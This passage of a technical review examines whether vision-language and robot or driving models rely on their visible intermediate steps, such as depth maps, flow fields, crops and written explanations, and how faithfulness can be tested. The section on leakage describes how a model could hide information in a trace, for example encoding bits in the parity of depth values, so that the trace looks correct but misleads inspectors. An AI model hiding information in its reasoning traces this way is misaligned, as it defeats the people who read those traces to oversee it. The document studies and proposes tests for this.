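Here c summarises everything except the depth tokens, w and b are learned, and σ keeps g between 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues start b at −4, which makes g about 0.02, and training determines how far each gate opens. If g stayed near 0 in every layer, the depth map could hardly have influenced the movement. A high g would be less conclusive, because these vectors, like CoVT's, can also contain information that the map doesn't show.

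Two choices in the final training stage may make the action depend less on the map. Half of the examples have no depth step, so the model is also trained to act without one. In the other half, Fang and colleagues replace 10 per cent of the depth tokens with random ones to prepare the model for its own mistakes when it controls a robot. This is sensible, but it makes a small error in the map less likely to explain a failed grasp.

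On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the standard model succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs and MolmoAct2-Think in 98.1 per cent. The largest gain was on long tasks, from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent. Over 2,000 runs, the overall difference is 18 successes, which could be due to chance. As with perception tokens, even a real gain could have come from the extra training rather than the map.

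### Flow that helps in training

A flow field is closer to an announcement of movement than a depth map is. *FlowVLA* has its model predict flow in a first stage of training, which uses videos of robots. From one frame the model predicts the flow field, and from both of these it predicts a later frame:

vₜ → fₜ → vₜ₊₁

The extractor RAFT supplies the example flow fields. The idea is that a model predicting the next frame directly can do quite well by copying the background, without learning how things move. In the paper's examples, a model trained that way generates videos in which the robot's arm suddenly vanishes. A person can also check the predicted flow against the predicted frame. If the flow shifts the cup 25 pixels left, the cup should be 25 pixels further left in the frame.

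The second stage trains the model to control a robot, and the sequence no longer includes flow fields. It consists of the instruction followed by alternating frames and actions. The robot's trace therefore contains no flow field that could explain its movements.

To find out what the flow contributed, the developers trained several versions and tested them on ten long tasks from LIBERO:

| First stage of training | Successful runs |
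|---|---|
| Frame, flow, next frame | 73.0% |
| Same order, but without training the model to predict the flow | 69.5% |
| No flow | 64.0% |
| All frames first, then all flow fields | 49.4% |

Flow in the first stage improved later control by nine points. More than half of that gain remained when the model received the flow fields but didn't have to predict them. *FlowVLA* attributes the poor result in the last row to the flow coming too late to help predict the next frame. That can't be the whole explanation, because this version did much worse than the one with no flow. The unusual order may have harmed learning in some other way.

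All four rows describe differently trained models, so they show only that flow is useful in training.

### The benefit without the trace

Zhong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-World*, remove the visible flow field from the model's predictions even during training. Their robot model has 0.87 billion parameters and learns about motion as follows:

1. RAFT computes the flow between the current frame and the frame 15 steps later.
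2. Software turns the flow field into a coloured picture, and an encoder turns the picture into a vector.
3. A small network learns to predict this vector from the current picture and the instruction.

When the robot acts, the small network still predicts the vector, but the system doesn't compute or draw a flow field. The system uses the predicted vector and a vector for the current picture to adjust the vision-language model's features, scaling each feature by at most 10 per cent and adding a small shift.

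Zhong and colleagues compared different prediction targets on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks:

| What the model learns to predict | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.6% |
| A vector for the future picture | 84.3% |
| A vector for the future flow | 91.1% |

They also trained a version that received random noise instead of the two vectors. It succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, about the same as the model that predicted nothing, so the extra parts of the network don't explain the gain. This is better evidence that the content of hidden vectors matters than most latent-token studies provide, though it again comes from retraining, not from swapping vectors during a run.

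These vectors are the only evidence a person has of what movement Evo-World expects. Zhong and colleagues tested how well a linear decoder could use them to predict the gripper's movement over the next 15 frames. The decoder did worse with the predicted vector, which is meant to represent future motion, than with the vector for the current picture. It explained 51 per cent of the variation in movement from the predicted vector, with a typical error in direction of 29 degrees, and 66 per cent from the current one, with an error of 21 degrees.

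Zhong and colleagues prevent action training from altering the part of the network that predicts motion. The vectors therefore keep the meaning they got from the flow fields, and action training can't make them encode other, hidden information, which would help anyone trying to build a better decoder. The separation also improved control, as success fell to 82.2 per cent without it.

Evo-World shows that a robot can benefit from learning about motion without producing a flow field for anyone to inspect.

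### Better driving without better reasons

Some driving models write an explanation before they choose a route. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined two versions of one such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The first was trained to imitate demonstrations, and the second was then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high reward.

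For 200 traffic scenes, an annotator compared the two explanations and judged whether each fitted the picture. The researchers separately recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the correct one, both sideways and along the road.

If the explanations guided the driving, better trajectories should mostly have come with better explanations, but the results were mixed. The second version reduced sideways errors most reliably when its explanation was also better. However, it often drove better even when its explanation was no better or the annotator preferred the first version's. When the two explanations were similar, the second version's advantage in errors along the road was about the same whether or not the explanations fitted the scene.

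The study had one annotator and split 200 scenes into several groups, some of them small. A more basic limit is that it compared explanations and trajectories without changing either, so even a perfect correlation could have meant only that the second version had better scene understanding, which improved its explanations and its driving separately.

### Why consistent steps are not enough

Foutter and colleagues then worked out what a faithful driving trace would have to look like. They treat it as a chain:

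o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Here o is the camera picture, z₁ a description of the scene, z₂ a reason for the manoeuvre, z₃ a decision such as "yield" or "turn right", and a the trajectory. Under this definition, a model is faithful if each step depends only on the one before. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the picture must not affect the trajectory except through the decision.

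Testing this requires interventions. As a substitute, Foutter and colleagues check whether pairs of steps fit together. R is 1 if a pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the score for a whole trace is

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

A single inconsistent pair makes F zero. Their proof that a faithful model always scores 1 has three steps:

1. In a faithful model, each step comes only from the one before. The proof takes it that a step produced this way also fits the previous one in meaning, and that a perfect judge does the scoring. Every neighbouring pair then scores 1.
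2. The reason and the trajectory aren't neighbours, but the reason affects the trajectory only through the decision. This pair therefore scores 1 as well.
3. All five factors are 1, so F is 1.

Consistency is thus necessary for faithfulness in this sense, but Foutter and colleagues also argue that it isn't sufficient. A model could brake based on the image alone and still write a consistent explanation that has no effect on the braking.

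The first step of the proof assumes a lot. Suppose a model overlooks a cyclist, writes "the road is clear" and drives on because of that sentence. The description doesn't fit the picture, so F is 0, yet the trace correctly explains why the car didn't brake. The trace is wrong but faithful in the more usual sense of the word. An inconsistency between picture and description is therefore evidence of a mistake, while one between decision and trajectory is better evidence that the words didn't control the car.

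The definition is also very strict. A decision such as "yield" can't determine the 24 points of a trajectory, so any practical model needs more information from the picture. The model Foutter and colleagues train has access to the picture at every step.

### Training a car to be consistent

To train the driving model for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that judges the five pairs. Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. The team then rewarded the driving model for accurate trajectories and for steps that Pinocchio judged consistent.

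The researchers tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. All the versions below started from the same model:

| Training | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits picture | Trajectory fits decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Reward for trajectory | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
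| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Reward for trajectory and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

The 4 and 18 per cent gains in faithfulness that the paper highlights are percentage-point differences from the third and second rows, respectively. They are gains in consistency, which the researchers themselves argue doesn't establish faithfulness. Training also rewarded the model for satisfying a critic that had learned from Gemini, which scored these results. People might have rated the improvement differently.

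Rewarding only trajectories also raised consistency, from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent. Driving and the consistency of explanations can therefore improve together on average, even though the comparison of the Alpamayo versions found no reliable link between the two in individual scenes.

Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards to 66 scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and cars on the wrong side of the road. They used Gemini to judge whether the written reasoning responded to the hazard, whether the trajectory did, and whether both responded in ways consistent with each other.

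| Model | Reasoning responded | Trajectory responded | Both, and they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trajectory and consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on trajectory only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes 7.6 per cent, compared with Alpamayo's 4.6 per cent, as 1.6 times the responsiveness. These percentages represent about five scenes and three scenes, which is far too few to establish an advantage.

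In the first row, the trajectory responded appropriately in about 21 scenes, but the reasoning responded to match in only five of them. In the other 16 or so, a reader of the trace would not have found the right reason for the car's behaviour, even though this model had trained on consistency. Some of the trajectory's responses may have been luck, for instance if the car was already slowing down.

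### From sentences to maps and paths

The driving traces are sentences, so these percentages don't apply to depth maps or flow fields, but the argument that consistency isn't sufficient still applies. A robot's depth map, path and movement may be consistent only because the model computed each of them from the same picture.

Geometric traces make some checks easier. Foutter and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether "yield" fits a trajectory, but software can measure the distance in pixels between MolmoAct's path and the gripper's actual route. A large gap would show that the path was a poor guide to the movement, unless the arm had slipped or hit something.

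A depth map is harder to check against a movement, because a correct map of the cup and the ball is consistent with reaching for either one or staying still. Errors in the map are more revealing. Suppose the map puts the cup at 1.0 metres, but it is at 0.8. If the gripper goes straight to the cup, the robot didn't take the distance from the map. If it reaches 20 centimetres too far, the robot may have relied on the map, or the model may have used the same wrong estimate for both the map and the movement. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to put the error into the map deliberately and record the robot's first movement, before new camera images let it correct itself.

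## Can training make the answer depend on the geometric step?

Putting an error into a depth map shows whether a trained model relies on the map. Developers can also try to build in that reliance during training. Many models could answer without using their crops and latent tokens because they still had the original picture. The most direct remedy is a bottleneck, a design in which the model computes its answer from only the question and the intermediate step.

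### A bottleneck for the cup and the ball

Most current models compute p(a | I, q, z), the probability of an answer a given the picture I, the question q and the step z. A bottleneck withholds the picture when the model answers, so the model computes p(a | q, z) instead. If an investigator swaps in a different step, the model gives the answer that matches the new step, because it has no other information about the scene. The model can still ignore the step, but only by guessing from the question, for instance by always choosing the object named first. A model that does better than such guesses must be using the step.

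Suppose a model has to answer from a depth map alone whether the red cup or the blue cup is nearer. The map doesn't record colour, so the model couldn't tell which cup is which, although it might tell a cup from a ball by the outline. Labels therefore have to pass through the bottleneck too, for example as a list that gives each object's name, such as "red cup", and a box around its pixels.

With the boxes, the model could again judge distance by height in the picture, comparing the boxes' vertical positions without using the depth map. The bottleneck makes the answer depend on the combined information that passes through it, but not necessarily on the depth map. To test whether the model uses the depths, an investigator would have to swap the two distances and leave the boxes unchanged.

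The model also loses every ability that the map and labels don't support. For example, it can't determine whether the cup is full unless the map or labels show it. Developers therefore usually block the direct route only in part, or only during training.

### Hiding visual tokens during training

*Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* presents GeoSR, a seven-billion-parameter model that receives ordinary visual tokens and features from a geometry extractor. In half of the training examples, the developers blank out 80 per cent of the visual tokens but keep the geometry features for the whole picture. For questions about moving scenes, they blank the patches where the geometry seems most relevant to the question. A learned gate sets how much of each feature comes from the picture and how much from the geometry. After training, the model receives all the visual tokens.

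The developers trained six versions and tested them on VSI-Bench, which has videos of mostly still rooms, and DSR-Bench, which has videos of moving things:

| Training | Still scenes | Moving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| No geometry, tokens blanked | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Geometry without the gate | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| Geometry without the gate, tokens blanked | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| Geometry with the gate | 50.9 | 64.9 |
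| Geometry with the gate, tokens blanked | 51.9 | 66.1 |

On moving scenes, adding geometry with the gate raised the score by 0.9 points in ordinary training and by 8.0 points when the developers blanked tokens during training. Most of that difference arose because blanking hurt the version without geometry, which fell from 64.0 to 58.1. The version with geometry gained only 1.2 points from blanking. This suggests that the model learned to fill the gaps from the geometry features, but all six versions were trained separately. The paper's main experiments don't change the geometry inside a trained model, so they don't show how many of its answers depend on the geometry when no tokens are blanked.

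The geometry here consists of hidden features, which a person can't read. The extractor computes them from the same video, so they may carry some colour and texture as well as geometry. A model trained with blanked tokens might partly learn to recover the missing appearance from these features.

In *Render to Reason*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) add a training task that needs geometry and leave the picture unchanged. The model gets five frames of a video and the camera position of a sixth, and has to predict what the sixth shows as a 16-by-16 grid of labels such as "floor", "table" or "wall". Adding geometry features raised the VSI-Bench score by 3.0 points with this task and by 0.1 points without it.

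Wu and colleagues also removed each source of information from a variant of the trained model. Without the geometry features, its grid resembled the last input frame instead of the requested view. Without the visual features, it couldn't produce sensible labels. So the grid depended on both. But the model doesn't produce a grid when it answers an ordinary question, so a person has nothing to inspect.

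### View Dropout

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model use a picture that a person can look at. The model receives two photographs of a room taken from different positions and draws a third picture before it answers. They compared three options for the third picture: a panorama that covers both views, a view from high in a corner, and the two photographs side by side with coloured marks on matching objects. They avoided depth maps because those would have required another network.

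Their method, View Dropout, works as follows:

1. For the first 500 training steps, the model learns normally to draw the picture and answer.
2. Over the next 1,500 steps, the researchers increasingly often hide a rectangle covering half of one photograph. They hide it only from the part of the computation that produces the answer.
3. For the remaining 5,000 steps, they hide such a rectangle every time.

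The part of the system that draws the third picture always has both full photographs. If the cup is in the half hidden during training, the answer is supposed to be based on the cup's position in the panorama. The researchers hide nothing when the system is in use.

They trained BAGEL, a model that can generate both text and pictures, on about 8,000 questions about computer-rendered rooms. They then tested it on new questions of the same type and on five outside benchmarks:

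| Picture drawn before answering | Rendered rooms, without dropout | With dropout | Outside benchmarks, without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | – | 35.1% | – |
| Panorama | 85.2% | 84.0% | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| View from a corner | 84.3% | 83.1% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| Marked matches | 85.4% | 85.3% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

Accuracy rose slightly on the outside benchmarks and fell slightly on the rendered rooms. The gain with panoramas is statistically significant on its own, but the method is sensitive to its settings. Yang and colleagues tried seven versions for panoramas, which varied how much of the photograph was hidden, scattered the hidden patches, or skipped the gradual start. Six scored between 32.2 and 36.8 per cent on the outside benchmarks, below the 37.6 per cent without dropout. They used the seventh for their main results because it scored best on those same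 benchmarks, so its 40.0 per cent is probably somewhat inflated. Another model, SenseNova-U1, improved by a similar amount, from 34.2 to 36.7 per cent.

To test dependence, the researchers let each trained model draw its panorama, then blocked the answer's access to it. The model with ordinary training did about as well as before, while the one trained with View Dropout lost accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, the researchers sorted the questions into six kinds and found a clear loss only on questions that compare or measure things across the two photographs, where accuracy fell by 10.1 points. With six kinds of question, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in seven, though a panorama should help with this kind.

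They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. The panorama received 65.2 per cent of the answer's visual attention after View Dropout and 63.6 per cent after ordinary training, even though the model with ordinary training could do without the panorama. A high attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a picture affects the answer.

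### Routes that remain open

View Dropout hides half a photograph from the answer, but it doesn't appear to stop visual information from reaching the answer through the question. The question comes between the photographs and the answer, so the model can add information from the photographs to its vectors for the question's words, and the answer can draw on those vectors. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking attention from the answer position to the image barely changed performance, because the text tokens already carried the visual information.

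The panorama step may also give the answer information that the finished image doesn't show. The model computes vectors at the panorama's positions while it has full access to both photographs, and the answer draws on those vectors, not on the finished pixels. The vectors could hold details of the cup that are missing from the panorama. This is an inference from the design, and blocking the whole panorama can't test it, because that removes the visible content and any hidden content together. A better test would feed the finished panorama back in as a new picture, process it without the photographs, and check whether the answers stay the same.

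Even a panorama that affects the answer may be a poor one. When Yang and colleagues gave true panoramas to Qwen3-VL-235B, its accuracy rose by 10.8 points. With panoramas drawn by the BAGEL model after View Dropout, its overall accuracy didn't change. They acknowledge that making an answer depend on a bad picture brings little benefit. A bad panorama would still help someone diagnose an error if the answer depends on it, because a misplaced object in the panorama would be a real cause of the wrong answer.

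### A strict bottleneck with nothing to read

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* closes every route except one, and keeps it closed in use. Its model, CVRR, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The developers first found that the vectors at the positions of the question's words were almost enough for the model to answer. When only those vectors went on to the later layers, accuracy was 75.4 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when the picture's vectors went too. They turned this side route into the bottleneck:

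1. The model processes the picture and the question together through its first 21 layers.
2. A single extra-trained layer then updates the question's vectors three times, consulting the picture's vectors each time.
3. The software deletes everything derived from the picture except the updated question vectors.
4. The remaining layers produce the answer from those vectors and the text of the question.

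The developers compared CVRR with the original model, a version that had the same extra training but kept the usual access to the picture, and six other latent-token models that they retrained with the same kind of bottleneck. MMVP uses pairs of similar pictures, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for both.

| Model | V* | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
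| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6% | 47.3% | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| Same extra training, no bottleneck | 80.6% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| CVRR | 81.2% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.7% |
| Best of the six others with a bottleneck | 39.8% | 2.7% | 38.8% | 33.1% |

CVRR lost accuracy only on MME-RealWorld-Lite, and the version without a bottleneck lost more. The six other models' accuracy fell sharply, and on V* they did about as well as a version of CVRR with no visual information, which scored 37.2 per cent. Their latent tokens evidently couldn't replace the picture, even after training in which nothing else was available. A bottleneck therefore avoids a large loss of accuracy only when the step already holds nearly everything the answer needs.

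CVRR's answers depend completely on its step. Replacing its vectors with those from a question that had a different answer cut accuracy on V* from 81.2 to 14.0 per cent. In another test, the developers swapped the vectors between paired MMVP pictures that had the same question but opposite answers, and accuracy fell from 73.3 to 26.7 per cent. The design more or less guarantees that these two figures add up to 100. With the swapped vectors, the model gives the answer it would have given for the other picture. Because the correct answers are opposite, that answer is right exactly when it would have been wrong for the other picture.

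A person learns almost nothing from this step, because it consists of vectors without a decoder. The developers could block parts of the picture to find which regions affected the answer at each update, and these regions changed between updates. This shows where the model got information but not what that information was. For example, a map of influential regions might highlight both the cup and the ball without showing which one the model treated as nearer.

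### Rewarding crops that are enough

Liu and colleagues, who found that wrong crops barely affected DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, also tried to fix the problem with a reward. They train a model by reinforcement learning, with several attempts at each question, and score each attempt as

r = r_accuracy + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

The last term is new. To compute r_s, another vision-language model tries to answer the question from the crops alone. If it succeeds, r_s is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The factor r_m is the average number of visual tokens in the crops across the attempts, divided by the number in this attempt. If the average is 400 and this attempt uses 200, r_m is 2. A tight crop around the cup therefore scores higher than a loose one, but a tight crop of the wrong object scores 0. Without r_m, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the whole picture, which is enough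 to answer the question but useless as an explanation.

They compared the resulting model with Pixel-Reasoner on V*:

| Measure | Pixel-Reasoner | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crops are enough to answer correctly | 40.98% | 75.92% |
| Crops support the model's own answer | 26.23% | 61.26% |
| Accuracy lost with wrong crops (points) | 1.64 | 3.66 |
| Accuracy lost with mistakes in the text (points) | 8.20 | 17.80 |

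The crops became much better, but the answers still depended on them only a little. Wrong crops lowered accuracy on V* by 3.66 points, or seven of 191 questions. On HR-Bench, they lowered it by 0.63 points for 4K pictures and 1.66 for 8K pictures, and neither loss was statistically significant. The effect of mistakes in the text also roughly doubled on V*, so the crops didn't become more important relative to the text. Some of the change may have come from different training data, because the new model learned from the DeepEyes questions.

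This result follows from the reward, which checks whether a different model could answer from the crops. It does not check whether the trained model used them, and that model can see the full picture throughout. Similarly, DeepEyes produced crops that were enough to answer 59.41 per cent of the questions, yet giving it wrong crops made almost no difference to its accuracy.

Sufficient crops still help a person check answers. Someone who sees a clear crop of a red cup can confirm the answer "red" without knowing how the model reached it. A correct depth map with the cup and ball marked would let them check an answer about distance in the same way. But this doesn't help them predict what the model will do when the crop or map is wrong. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between better crops and higher accuracy, though they report that overall accuracy remained competitive.

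### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Before vision-language models used depth maps, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described networks that first predict properties chosen by people, then compute the answer only from those properties. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, such a network might first predict the colour of its wings and the shape of its beak. A person can read the predicted properties, correct one and see whether the predicted species changes. A depth map would work in the same way if the model computed its answer only from the map, with a distance at each pixel instead of a list of properties.

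*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that such properties can encode more information than their names describe, a problem called leakage. A network usually expresses a property as a number, such as 0.83 for "red wings". A person reads both 0.83 and 0.81 as "probably red", but the later part of the network can respond differently to them. If training rewards only the final answer and a rough match to the labels, these small differences can come to encode information other than whether the wings are red.

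Pictures leave far more room for hidden information. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler examined a system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the system for rebuilding the original photographs closely. The rebuilt photographs contained details that a street map doesn't show. They found that the network had hidden these details in the map as faint patterns that people could barely see.

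A depth map could hide information in the same way. Suppose a map of 640 by 480 pixels stores distances to the nearest millimetre. Changing a distance by one millimetre makes no visible difference, so each pixel can carry one hidden bit, set by whether the last digit is odd or even. That is 307,200 bits, enough for about 38,000 characters of text. A single bit would be enough to record that the cup was named first. Every visible distance could be correct, and swapping in a different map would change the answer, even though the model might not have used the distances to reach it.

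Coarser steps leave less room for leakage. A depth step of 100 tokens from a codebook of 128 entries can hold at most 700 bits, and a camera pose written as eight small whole numbers can hold far less. But rounding also removes precision that some questions need, which limits how far a developer can reduce leakage this way.

Leakage also requires that training on answers can change the step. A frozen extractor isn't trained on the final answer, so training doesn't push it to hide the order of the names in its depth map. A crop's pixels are copied from the photograph, so a model can't hide a pattern in them, although it could in principle encode information in the crop's location. The risk is greatest when one network learns to generate the step and the answer together.

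None of these training methods comes with a measurement of leakage in a depth map or flow field. The closest evidence is the swap test by Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, in which replacing the models' own depth tokens with codebook tokens from a reference map raised accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen if the answers had relied on information hidden in the models' own tokens. The result is reassuring, but only for the two models and one task tested.

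A direct test for a model that writes depth maps could go as follows:

1. Round every distance to the nearest centimetre, or add noise too weak for a person to notice, and check whether the answers change.
2. Try to predict from the map something it shouldn't contain, such as the order of the names in the question.
3. Replace the map with another that shows the same distances but that the model didn't write.

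If the answers don't change after rounding and replacement, and the order of the names can't be recovered, the answers probably depend on the visible distances. Sensitivity to weak noise would be harder to interpret, because a network can be fragile even when there is no hidden information.

### What readable geometry costs

If people want to be sure of reading everything that passes through the step, the geometry can be ordinary text. The experiments on GeoReader, in which hidden tokens carry the camera poses, give an idea of the price. Li and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter model on the same MindCube questions with geometry in different forms. They did this once with poses derived from the benchmark's annotations and once with poses estimated by Depth Anything 3:

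| Form of the geometry | Annotated poses | Estimated poses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Descriptions as extra training examples only | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| Model writes descriptions before answering | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| Descriptions supplied with the question | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Hidden tokens, trained on all photographs together | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Hidden tokens, trained on pairs of photographs | 89.2% | 81.1% |

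With estimated poses, which are all that most users would have, the best hidden tokens' lead over supplied descriptions shrank from 8.2 points to 1.9, or about 20 of 1,050 questions. Hidden tokens also aren't inherently better, since the version trained on all photographs together did worse than written descriptions with both kinds of pose. Once the geometry was ready, both systems took about half a second per question, so supplied descriptions weren't noticeably slower.

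The model did much worse when it had to write the descriptions itself, and it took 2.5 seconds. This task is harder because the model had to work out the poses from the photographs. When its training descriptions were based on estimated poses, it scored slightly lower than a model with no geometry. Readable text representing the model's own perception was therefore the least efficient option here, although a stronger model might write better descriptions.

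GeoReader's tokens have some protection against leakage. The network that makes them receives only geometry and stays frozen during answer training, so they can't come to encode the colour of the cup. The gate that scales them depends on the photographs and the question, but it adds only one number for each kind of geometry. GeoReader's accuracy was 89.2 per cent with the token-making network frozen and 76.4 per cent when answer training could change it. The researchers credit freezing with the difference. But the frozen network scored only 78.6 per cent when its tokens went straight into the model, without the gate and the learned conversion beside it, so those two parts probably produced most of the gain.

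A person could also have the original vision-language model translate the tokens back into words, as it did when the researchers trained the token-making network. But that model also had the photographs, so a correct description may have come partly from them. Pairing the photographs with tokens from a different scene would show which source the description matched. The model that gives the final answer has had further training, so it may use the tokens differently from the model that describes them.

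Written descriptions in the prompt can be read without translation, but the model can still use the photographs to reach its answer. Li and colleagues report results for swapped and removed geometry only for the hidden tokens. Someone who chose the written version because it is easier to inspect would first have to change "left" to "right" in the description and check whether the answer changed too.
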